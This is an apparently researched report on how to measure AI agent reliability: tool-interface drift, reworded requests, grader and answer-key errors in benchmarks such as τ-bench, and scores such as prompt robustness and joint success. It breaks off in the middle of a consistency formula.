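The replication supports the overall advantage of natural language over structured calls, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. Somma and colleagues report 62.3% accuracy with natural language and 47.4% with structured calls. Two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL, produced 627 of the 755 technical errors in the structured condition, and the researchers scored both models as 0% in that condition. Before this correction, the structured average was 51.9%, which would reduce the advantage from about 15 points to 10.

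Results for the same model also differed widely between the two studies. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85.3% with structured calls in the original study and 18.8% in the replication, which points to a problem with the software connecting the model to the test. Kimi K2 gained 50 points from natural language in the original and lost 0.6 in the replication. GPT-5 gained 1.6 points in the replication, and three models did better with structured calls. A developer whose model already handles structured calls well may therefore gain little from switching to natural language.

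Neither study used tools with parameters. An airline agent has to choose a tool and also supply a booking number and a new date, but a list of yes-or-no answers can't include the number or the date.

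## What happens when a familiar tool or screen changes?

An airline that reviews every tool before launch can still have problems later, because providers change tools even when the tools' purpose stays the same. Suppose the company that runs the flight search renames its `date` parameter to `departure_date`. The airline's agent can read the new name and use it, because the harness normally shows the language model the current list of tools and the model doesn't remember earlier runs. Problems arise when the model is still given outdated information, such as a saved copy of the tool list or an example in the developer's instructions that uses `date`.

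### Rejected calls and silent mistakes

If the agent follows the old example, the search tool returns an error for the missing `departure_date`. The agent can then correct the name and try again, which takes one extra step. A new required field often works the same way. If the tool starts to require a cabin class, a call without one fails, and the agent can look up the customer's current class. But if the agent guesses the class instead, the tool will accept the call even when the guess is wrong.

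Now suppose the provider keeps the name `date` but switches from day-first to month-first dates. For a customer who wants to fly on 13 March 2027, the agent still sends `13/03/2027`. The tool rejects the call because there is no thirteenth month. For a customer who wants to fly on 6 March, the agent sends `06/03/2027`, which is valid in both formats, so the tool searches for flights on 3 June. The agent gets a normal list of flights and may book one. A developer who tested the new format only with 13 March would conclude that the agent recovers well.

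Changed output can mislead an agent even when its call was correct. If a flight search used to list the cheapest flight first and now lists the earliest, an agent told to offer the first result may offer a more expensive flight without getting an error message. One safeguard against misread dates is to have the agent look up a booking after changing it and tell the customer the date in words, such as "Thursday, 3 June", so the customer can easily notice a mistake. This works only if the lookup returns the date in a form the agent can't misread.

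### What interface drift costs a small model

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) measured how much such changes harm a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and tested whether software around the model can undo the damage. They added out-of-date examples and marketing language to tool descriptions, renamed and reordered parameters, and added tools with similar descriptions. They call all these changes interface drift, although adding a tool doesn't change the original one. They did not test new required fields or reformatted output.

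The experiment used 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, in which several people talk and the details of the tool call are scattered across their messages, and 200 single-message requests from the Berkeley benchmark. The Berkeley tools changed more, with three tools added per task instead of one. After the changes, the model failed 22 DICE-BENCH tasks and 45 Berkeley requests that it had previously got right. It would probably have failed some of these on a second attempt even if the tools had stayed the same.

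On DICE-BENCH, the researchers also made each kind of change separately.

| Change | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Out-of-date examples and marketing language | 1.3 |
| Renamed and reordered parameters | 0.7 |
| One added tool | 4.7 |
| All of these together | 5.0 |

Adding a tool caused most of the loss, and renaming caused very little. But each of these tasks originally came with a single tool, so the model couldn't choose the wrong one until another was added. One more tool would probably matter less to an airline agent that already has 13. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison on the Berkeley requests, so the cause of the larger loss there is unclear.

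The researchers invented the changes, but they resemble real ones. They checked 11 entries in the official change logs of Notion and Stripe. Six matched the experiment's changes to descriptions and parameters, three resembled its added tools, and two were larger redesigns that the experiment didn't cover.

### Repairing a failed call

The repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, needs no retraining. It rewrites each tool's entry as a short card that lists the tool's name, description, required fields and the type of value each field takes. After the model writes a call, an ordinary program checks it against the current definition and lists any errors, such as a missing field. If the call doesn't name a tool, the model first gets another chance to pick one. The model then receives the conversation, the card, the faulty call and the list of errors, and writes a corrected call to the chosen tool.

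| | DICE-BENCH | Berkeley requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the changes | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy after repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Newly failed calls that the repair fixed | 19 of 22 | 33 of 45 |
| Calls that triggered a repair | 16% | 32% |
| Extra tokens | 33% | 47% |

A second attempt without the specific error messages would not have achieved this. In separate runs, repeating the request raised accuracy by only one or two points, and telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the available tools raised it by about four. In another run on the Berkeley requests, each repair took 13 seconds, which added about 3.5 seconds to the average request.

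The table slightly overstates how well the method undoes drift, because the repair also fixed mistakes unrelated to the changes. Of the 29 calls the repair corrected on DICE-BENCH, the model had got 10 wrong with the original tools too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also report that the repair broke no correct calls. The design nearly guarantees this, because the repair acts only on calls that fail the check.

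For the same reason, the repair can't catch a valid call with the wrong meaning, such as a search for 3 June instead of 6 March. Only two of the 22 newly failed calls on DICE-BENCH were like this, and none of the 45 on the Berkeley requests were. But silent mistakes could be more common with changes the researchers didn't test, because renaming a field tends to produce visible errors, while changing a date format often doesn't.

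Repair also helped some models more than others. Llama 4 Scout often left out the tool's name, and repair fixed only one of its 11 newly failed calls. GPT-4o mini had less to gain, since the changes lowered its accuracy on the Berkeley requests only from 86.5% to 84.0%. Repair raised it to 86.0%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

### Changes to what a tool returns

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each task needed only one call to one of 16 simulated tools, which did jobs such as planning a route or checking a permission. The researchers changed the tools' names and descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output, or the conditions under which it ran, for example by adding a timeout. They made each change at light, medium and heavy strength.

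Robustness is an average of success rates. For each of the four families of changes, Zheng and colleagues average the success rates at the three strengths:

family robustness = (light + medium + heavy) / 3

A model's overall robustness is the average of its scores on the four families. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 96.8% with changed tools, 78.5% with changed requests, 56.8% with changed output and 74.5% with changed running conditions, for an average of 76.6%. This was the highest of the seven models' overall scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, at 66.4%. On the unchanged tasks, the seven models averaged 97.9%.

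The table shows the average success rate of the seven models, calculated from their individual results.

| What changed | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| User's request | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Running conditions | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% | 68.8% |
| Tool's output | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% | 45.5% |

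Changes to the output hurt every model most, and even light ones caused many failures. The worst kind removed information from the result and cut the success rate to 14.2%. Some of those tasks may have been impossible. A human annotator examined 60 of them and could recover at least part of the answer in all the light cases, but in only 35% of the heavy ones. In the remaining cases, it would have been sensible for an agent to admit it couldn't tell, but the benchmark would have counted that as a failure. Missing information doesn't explain the whole result, because the success rate for the other three kinds of output change averaged about 56%, which is still lower than for any other family of changes.

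The results for changed requests also depend on what counts as the same task. Light changes mostly rephrased the request and lowered scores by about two points. Heavier ones made quantities vague, added a second goal or contradicted an earlier instruction. In real use, an agent could ask the user which instruction to follow, but in these tasks it had nobody to ask. About 90% of the failures in this family came from choosing the wrong tool, so better advice about arguments should not have helped. The researchers confirmed this with GPT-5.4 mini, which completed 21 of 30 such tasks both before and after they told it to reason step by step about the arguments.

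Another small test suggests an easy remedy for obscure tool names. When the researchers put a plain alternative next to each changed name, GPT-5.4 mini went from 21 to 30 successes out of 30. This largely reversed their own change, but a developer whose provider introduces a name like `svc_217` could also add a plain alternative in the harness.

A new release of a tool often changes several things at once, which can lower an agent's success rate more than any of the changes alone. In tests of five pairs of medium-strength changes, the models succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% when they faced only the harder change in each pair. The two most damaging pairs combined competing information in the output with either similar-looking tools or a contradictory request.

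### When the screen changes

Agents that click and type on a screen depend on its appearance and content rather than on tool parameters. For *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose design and text an evaluator can change through a settings file. They gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, and checked the apps' final state. The apps came in eight versions: the default, a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, an ornate font, a German translation, and one each with long, misleading and adversarial descriptions.

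The success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 4% to 63% across the eight versions, excluding tasks it failed in all of them. With all tasks included, the range was 2% to 29%. The table shows results on all tasks for five of the agents.

| Agent | Default version | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (ornate font) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
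| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (ornate font) |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% (German, adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading text) |

The two strongest agents were fairly stable. Each task had only about three runs per version, so chance could explain all of GPT-4o's range and much of Claude's. Larger models in the computer-use study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues were also fairly stable, losing at most 5.5 points from cosmetic changes.

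UI-TARS lost far more when the apps switched to a dark theme. It works only from screenshots, while the other agents in the table also received a text list of the buttons and fields on the page, which a colour change doesn't affect. In a smaller test, GPT-4o completed every task with that text and at most 11% without it, whichever theme or language the apps used.

The dark theme's effect on UI-TARS depended on screen size. In a separate test at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the agent completed 69% of tasks with the default theme and 6% with the dark one. At 1,280 by 720 pixels, it completed 63% with the default theme and 61% with the dark one. A developer would have missed the failure by testing only the smaller screen, and might have blamed the theme alone after testing only the larger one.

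Averages can also hide opposite effects on different tasks. UI-TARS removed a saved place from the map in every run with the German version and in none with the dark theme. GPT-4o's success rate at forwarding a message ranged from 0% to 43% across the versions, although its overall average hardly changed. The figures for single tasks come from few runs, so the exact percentages mean little.

### Why two studies disagree about changed formats

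Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that they kept, on average, 95% of their original success when the format of tools and data changed. Zheng and colleagues found that renaming a tool's output fields, reordering them, or moving them to a different level reduced success to 46.0%.

The two teams calculate robustness differently, but this explains very little of the gap. The Princeton score is relative to each model's original success rate, while Zheng and colleagues report the plain success rate after the change. Their models completed 97.9% of the unchanged tasks, so converting their 46.0% to a relative score raises it only to 0.47.

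The choice of models can't explain the gap either. Both studies included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept only 43% and 49% of their original success when Zheng and colleagues changed the output. If both had kept as little of it in the Princeton test, the average for all 15 models could not have exceeded 0.93, even if the other 13 had lost nothing. So at least one of the two must have kept more of its success in the Princeton test.

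The studies disagree less when we compare similar changes. With medium-strength changes to tool names and descriptions, the models that Zheng and colleagues tested kept about 94% of their original success, close to the Princeton average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also measured a small loss for renamed parameters. All three studies suggest that an agent usually copes with a new name if it can see the current definition.

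That leaves changes to the structure of the output, where the studies differ in several ways at once:

- **Strength.** The Princeton renamings were mild, such as `reservationId` for `reservation_id`, whereas Zheng and colleagues also moved values to different places in the result. Both teams use the label "medium", but they define it separately.
- **Tasks.** A Princeton airline agent that misreads a result can look up the booking again or notice the problem later in the conversation. In ToolRobustBench, the agent gets one altered result and has to give its answer.
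- **Scoring.** An airline agent can misread a field it doesn't need and still leave the database correct. ToolRobustBench compares the agent's answer with the expected result, so the same mistake may count as a failure.

The required answer format may cause some of DeepSeek V4 Flash's failures. The model completed only 75% of the unchanged tasks in the output family, compared with at least 98% in the other families. The other six models had no such difficulty, so the format can't explain their failures.

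Neither study varied the strength of the changes, the task and the scoring separately, so their results can't show how much each one matters. An evaluator could find out by using the mild Princeton renamings in ToolRobustBench's tasks, then using ToolRobustBench's rearranged output in the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice. A score of 0.95 is therefore not evidence that an airline's agent can handle a redesigned search result.

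## When does a different result count as a failure?

An evaluator who changes a request and sees the success rate fall can blame the agent only if the changed task still has the same correct outcome and the grader recognises that outcome when the agent reaches it. Otherwise, the agent may have responded correctly to a different task, or completed the task and been marked as failing.

*POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of sensitivity to wording, calls changes that meet the first condition "intent-preserving". For an agent, the correct outcome depends on the airline's policy and the customer's bookings as well as the customer's intent.

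### Six changes to one request

Suppose a customer wants to move a flight from Friday to Saturday, and the fare allows it. Each change below can either preserve or alter the correct outcome. In the last row, the customer instead asks to cancel both legs of a trip and have them refunded.

| Change | Same correct outcome | Different correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Shift" instead of "move" | "Credit" instead of "refund", if a credit is a voucher |
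| Added detail | The customer mentions a sister's birthday | The customer mentions a funeral, if the airline has bereavement rules |
| Changed mind | "Sunday, sorry, I mean Saturday" | "Saturday, actually make it Sunday" |
| Politer tone | "Would you mind moving my flight?" | "Would it be possible to move my flight?", if the customer is only asking |
| Translation | German "Samstag" becomes "Saturday" | German "halb acht" (7:30) becomes "half eight", which means 8:30 in Britain |
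| Shorter request | "Cancel my trip", if both legs are refundable | "Cancel my trip", if only one leg is refundable |

If a customer changes their mind and this changes the outcome, that is still easy to test, because the evaluator can replace Saturday with Sunday in the expected end state. But if the agent has already moved the flight when the customer picks Sunday, the correct end state may include a second fee.

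"Cancel my trip" is harder to judge. If only one leg is refundable, the customer may want to cancel both and lose some money, or cancel one and keep the other. The agent should explain this and ask which they prefer, so the simulated customer needs to have an answer ready. An evaluator who expects an immediate cancellation will count this sensible question as a failure.

Translation can also violate the second condition. An agent that replies in German may write a total as "1.250 Euro", and a grader that searches the reply for "1250" won't find it.

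### Checking a relation between two results

Software testers often can't tell what a program's correct output is, which they call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, avoids this by checking how two outputs relate to each other. For example, a tester may not know whether a flight search has found every flight from New York to Seattle. But if they repeat the search for nonstop flights only, every flight it returns should also appear in the wider search. If one doesn't, at least one of the two results is wrong.

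The relation for a rewording is that both versions of the request should lead to the same end state. An evaluator can check this without knowing what the end state should be, but will miss a mistake the agent makes both times. If the airline agent books 3 June instead of 6 March for both versions, the results match. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a similar weakness in automatically extracted graders for computer tasks. Of 135 final checks, 76 referred only to values computed during the run, so they could accept outputs that agreed with each other but were wrong. Putting known correct values into the checks fixed this.

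Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, adapted metamorphic testing to agents. Each relation has two parts: a change to the task description, and the expected relation between the end states before and after the change. In most cases the two end states should get the same verdict:

v(S_f, S_0) = v(S′_f, S_0)

Here S_0 is the starting state, S_f is the end state after the original request, S′_f is the end state after the changed request, and v is a check that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The equation also holds when both runs fail, so Gupta reports success rates as well.

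One task asks for the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The database has two flights, priced at 300 and 500, and the agent passes if Bob has a confirmed reservation on the cheaper one. The agent can search in any order and reply in any words. Since Gupta wrote the right answer into each check, the oracle problem doesn't arise. The relation is still useful because one check can grade every version of a request. As Gupta describes it, though, this check would also pass an agent that booked both flights. Comparing the whole database with a goal state, as Yao and colleagues do in τ-bench, would catch the extra booking.

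### What the fall in ReliabilityBench measures

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran each model twice per setting, using two agent designs with and without injected tool faults.

The lighter level of change used synonyms, different date formats and reordered constraints. The stronger level added paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% at the stronger level, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

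Gupta takes Gemini's fall as evidence of brittleness to paraphrasing, but the stronger level mixes paraphrases with other changes. A correction such as "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" gives the agent a wrong value to discard, which could be harder than understanding a new phrase. Gupta reports that the steepest drop came at the lighter level, so rewording probably caused part of the fall. The experiment didn't test each kind of change separately, so we don't know how much.

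The sample is also small. Gemini's percentages match 155 and 141 successes out of 160, so they pool the runs with and without tool faults. Each task accounts for eight of those runs, so two tasks that began to fail almost every time could account for the whole fall.

### Is sensitivity to wording a grading error?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from how the answers were graded. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but kept the questions the same. They graded the answers with the usual methods, which either compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options or extract an answer by fixed rules. They also had a language model read the question, the correct answer and the response, and judge whether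 the response meant the same as the correct answer.

On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual grading ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged the answers by meaning, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A language model isn't always necessary, since on mathematics problems a program that simplified expressions and checked whether they were equal gave results about as stable as the judge's.

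The study's own human check still found some sensitivity to the template. People judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues consider this high, but the other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and wrongly under others. These differences don't show up in the average when gains and losses offset each other. Some may also be due to chance, since the model answered only once per template.

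Exact matching clearly inflated the effect of wording on the tool calls that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor tested. It explains the effect less well on τ-bench, where success depends mainly on the database. Even so, the prompt robustness scores of 13 agents on Princeton's 26 verified airline tasks range from 0.74 to 1.00. Chance explains some of that range because there are so few tasks, but the format of the agents' answers can explain very little of it. The scores address only the objection about grading, because an accurate grader can't correct for rewordings that changed the task.

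Some tasks graded by end state are also graded on the text of the reply. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer cancelled two reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent left the database in the right state and correctly answered $708. It failed because the grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

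Replacing such checks with a language model doesn't easily solve the problem. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with programmed end-state checks on 99 customer-service transcripts. The two agreed on 74% of the transcripts, but given how often each gave a pass, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. They may have checked partly different requirements, so their disagreements don't show which one was wrong. An evaluator can limit the problem by using the end state to grade what the agent did and a model only to grade what the agent said.

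### Errors in the airline tasks

Yao and colleagues tried to give every τ-bench task a single correct end state. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues reviewed the tasks at Amazon and found many that didn't meet this goal (*SABER*, 2025). One answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do. Another key accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected an equally valid one with three free bags. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer's instructions lacked a necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards to use.

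The errors hid large differences between models. After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks, GPT-5 went from last to first of the three models they tested.

| Model | Success on original airline tasks | Success on corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion before they knew of the Amazon audit. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the flawed tasks must have averaged about 1.6%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent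 failed, though they checked each task by hand before excluding it.

Rabanser and colleagues' main results exclude the 24 tasks they counted as faulty based on the Amazon audit. The table gives averages for the 13 agents on each of Princeton's two lists. Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and the safety score reflects how often and how badly the agent broke rules such as the requirement to charge the correct amount.

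| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Calibration improved because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't improve, probably because agents fail impossible tasks consistently.

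Impossible tasks also leave prompt robustness unchanged. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 25 sound tasks in their original wording and 72% when an evaluator rewords them. Adding 25 impossible tasks halves both figures, to 40% and 36%. The ratio of the second figure to the first stays at 0.9, but the drop shrinks from 8 points to 4. Ambiguous tasks have a less predictable effect, because rewording them can lead the agent towards or away from the answer in the key.

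Evaluators should also state which version of the benchmark they used. According to *tau bench explained*, a guide from the vendor Future AGI, the 2024 version no longer receives corrections, and its 2026 successor includes more than 75 task fixes.

### How to validate a set of rewordings

Before testing any agent, the evaluator can give two people each reworded request, along with the customer's bookings and the airline's policy, but not the original request. Each person independently writes down the end state they expect. If both answers match the original task's end state, the rewording is valid. This is more useful than asking whether two texts mean the same thing, because annotators in the study by Penha and colleagues agreed only moderately on that question. The check would also have exposed the problem with GPT-4o's customer who has "a few bags with me", since the two people might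 well disagree on how many bags to check in.

Language models can check the rewordings first, but they can't replace human readers, because they may overlook the same missing detail as the model that wrote the rewording. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in conversation, used two model judges and a human verifier to check every altered τ-bench dialogue.

The next step is to run a reference agent, a strong agent that isn't part of the comparison, several times on both versions. A success shows that the task is possible and the grader accepts a correct result, but not that the meaning stayed the same, because a rewording that gives away part of the answer is easier to pass. If the agent handles the original but keeps failing the rewording, someone should read the transcripts to find out why. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks on which more capable agents do worse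 than weaker ones, and that warning sign also works here. The evaluator shouldn't automatically discard whatever the reference agent fails, since that would remove the difficult wordings that the test is meant to find.

The grader should also be tested. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document editing, compared 128 of its grader's decisions with human judgements. They agreed on 122, and in the other six the grader wrongly passed three results and wrongly failed three. *DocOps* also planted 180 errors in the documents, and the grader caught 174. An evaluator studying rewordings should also give the grader correct results in unusual forms, such as "Miami, FL" for "Miami, Florida", to see whether it accepts them.

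The evaluator should report results separately for rewordings that remain in dispute. Suppose an agent completes 82% of the original tasks, and the two readers agree on 110 of 130 rewordings. If the agent passes 88 of those 110 and 8 of the 20 disputed ones, its prompt robustness is 0.98 on the agreed rewordings and 0.90 on all of them. Most of its apparent sensitivity to wording then comes from requests that people also read differently. The readers have to sort the rewordings before anyone sees the agents' results, or they will be tempted to call a rewording disputed because an agent they favour failed it.

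## Which scores show unreliability that an average hides?

Suppose an evaluator has checked that every rewording keeps the customer's meaning and that the grader accepts every correct result. An airline agent completes 80% of the tasks in their original wording and 80% in a new one. These equal averages can hide an effect of the wording, because the agent may have failed different tasks each time.

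### Ten tasks in two wordings

Suppose an agent attempts each of ten tasks twice, once in the original wording and once reworded by the evaluator. It fails tasks 1 and 2 in the original wording, and tasks 3 and 4 in the new wording.

| Result | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both wordings | 5 to 10 | 6 |
| Succeeds only in the original wording | 3 and 4 | 2 |
| Succeeds only in the new wording | 1 and 2 | 2 |
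| Fails in both wordings | None | 0 |

The agent's prompt robustness is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.0, the best possible score. But it succeeds on only six tasks with both wordings, because rewording made it fail tasks 3 and 4, two of its eight original successes. It newly succeeded on tasks 1 and 2, so the average stayed the same even though customers who need tasks 3 and 4 are worse off.

The cap at 1 can also hide changes. An agent that completed 60% of the original tasks and 80% of the reworded ones would also score 1.0, even though at least a fifth of its results changed.

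Comparing results task by task shows these changes but not their cause. The agent above got the same result with both wordings on 60% of tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the wording, would get the same result twice on 68% of tasks on average (64% succeeding twice and 4% failing twice). With only ten tasks, 60% could easily be chance, so the evaluator also needs to repeat the original wording and use the agreement between those runs as a baseline.

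### Six scores and their formulas

In the table, p(t, w) is the share of runs that succeed on task t in wording w. W is the number of wordings of each task, including the original, and m(t) is the average of p(t, w) over those wordings.

| Score | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | How often does the agent succeed if all wordings are equally common? | Average of p(t, w) over all tasks and wordings |
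| Prompt robustness | How much of its original success does the agent keep on average? | min(success rate on rewordings / success rate on originals, 1) |
| Worst wording | How often does the agent succeed with the least favourable wording of each task? | Average over tasks of the lowest p(t, w) |
| Spread | How much does success on a task depend on the wording? | Average over tasks of √(Σ (p(t, w) − m(t))² / W) |
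| Paired agreement | How often do two wordings of a task lead to the same result? | (pairs that both succeed + pairs that both fail) / all pairs |
| Joint success | On how many tasks does every wording succeed on every run? | Tasks without a failed run / all tasks |

Mean success gives every wording the same weight, so it can mislead if customers rarely use some of them. Suppose an agent fails on one of four wordings and succeeds on the other three. Its mean success is 75%, but if only one customer in a hundred uses the failing wording, 99% of customers get the right result. The worst-wording score doesn't depend on how often customers use each wording. It suits a task where even a rare failure is serious, such as a cancellation that the airline can't reverse.

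Joint success falls as the evaluator adds wordings or runs, even if the agent stays the same. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every attempt succeeds four times in a row 96% of the time, but 16 times in a row only 85% of the time. A joint score means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of attempts.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt a task that has four wordings, and each succeeds 75% of the time. One, the wording-sensitive agent, always succeeds on three wordings and always fails on the fourth. The other, the erratic agent, has a 75% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the wording. The table gives their true scores, which an evaluator could approach with very many runs.

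| Score | Wording-sensitive agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 75% | 75% |
| Prompt robustness | 0.67, or undefined | 1.0 |
| Worst wording | 0% | 75% |
| Spread | 43 points | 0 points |
| Agreement between two different wordings | 50% | 62.5% |
| Agreement between two runs of the same wording | 100% | 62.5% |
| Joint success, one run of each wording | 0% | 32% |
| Joint success, four runs of each wording | 0% | 1% |

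Prompt robustness depends on which wording the evaluator calls the original. The wording-sensitive agent keeps two-thirds of its success if the original is a wording it succeeds on, but the formula divides by zero if the original is the one it fails on.

Repeating a single wording four times does not reliably distinguish the agents. On pass^4, the probability that all four runs succeed, the wording-sensitive agent scores 1 on three of the wordings and 0 on the fourth, while the erratic agent scores 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, on each. A tester who chose a wording that works would conclude that the wording-sensitive agent never fails. Four successes in a row could come from either agent, because the erratic agent also produces them about a third of the time. Only a mixture of successes and failures would rule out the wording-sensitive agent.

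Trying each wording once doesn't reliably distinguish the two agents either. The wording-sensitive agent always succeeds in exactly three of four runs, and the erratic agent gets the same result 42% of the time. The evaluator has to run several wordings several times each.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When particular wording causes the failures, a developer can search for that wording and correct the agent's instructions, and a customer who rephrases the request will succeed. Rephrasing a request to the erratic agent helps no more than repeating it. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about two models with equal success rates. Developers can investigate or restrict the tasks that one model always fails, but they can't do this for a model that fails different tasks in each run.

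Joint success over 16 attempts barely distinguishes the two agents, because it is close to zero for both. The success rate on the worst wording and the spread do distinguish them, but chance distorts both scores when there are few runs. The erratic agent's true success rate is 75% on every wording, but with five runs per wording, its lowest observed rate would average about 55%, because the lowest of four noisy results is usually below the true rate.

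### Sixteen correct answers to simple questions

Google DeepMind released a benchmark in November 2026 that uses joint success as its main score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 elementary prompts, which are grouped in 136 families of four. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another, given in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

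Each model answered every prompt six times. A model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if all 16 sampled attempts, four per prompt, are correct (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues call this score family pass^4 and compare it with family pass@4, which requires at least one success in four attempts.

The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five reached 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored the 92.4% and answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues confirm that 92.4% was the highest score. The gap was much wider for the weakest model, which scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4 but 18.6% on family pass^4, so it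 could find nearly all the answers but not reliably.

The 92.4% is probably an average over the possible ways of choosing four of the six answers. It is evidently not a simple count of families, because 92.4% of 136 is 125.7. With the usual estimator for pass^4, a prompt with one wrong answer out of six scores C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one-third. If the other three prompts in the family are perfect, the family also scores one-third, because its score is the product of the four prompt scores. The model therefore loses two-thirds of the credit for that family because of one wrong answer in 24.

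Astra's errors were also concentrated in a small number of families. If it had an independent 97.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could still fail most multi-step tasks as its errors add up. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, a model that is right 97% of the time would fail more than half of all 23-step tasks. But errors that cluster on particular kinds of question would make some tasks fail repeatedly and leave others unaffected, and an agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

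Humanity's First Exam doesn't measure this kind of unreliability, because it has no multi-step tasks. Kelly and colleagues limited it to single questions without tools, so that neither tools nor a harness could affect the results. An airline agent could answer every question correctly and still send the wrong date to a booking tool.

The four prompts in a family can also differ in more than wording. Faisal explains that the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout of the picture while keeping the same underlying logic. A question about different mugs in a new picture can be harder to answer, so a failure may have nothing to do with wording. Images appear in 79 of the 136 families, according to Rojas, and visual perception errors caused 73% of all wrong answers. These results are weak evidence about an agent that reads bookings as text.

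The questions also aren't a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a seed question, which they kept only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore show how models do on simple questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, and everyday reliability may be better. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the seed questions correctly on a single attempt. Someone with that chance on each of four questions would get all four right only about 68% of the time.

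An evaluator could apply this score to an airline agent by running four wordings of each task four times each and checking the end state after every run. If only the wording changes, a low joint score can come only from the wording or chance, and the spread of results within and between wordings shows how much each contributes. Gupta's ReliabilityBench tests agents with repeated runs, changed requests and tool faults in combination.

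### How a consistency score gave every mixed result a zero

Rabanser and colleagues also score how well repeated runs of the same request agree, a measure they call outcome consistency. In their example, an airline agent approves a customer's refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. The score should be 1 when all runs end the same way and 0 when they split evenly.

Princeton's *Methodology* gives the original formula:

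consistency = 1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

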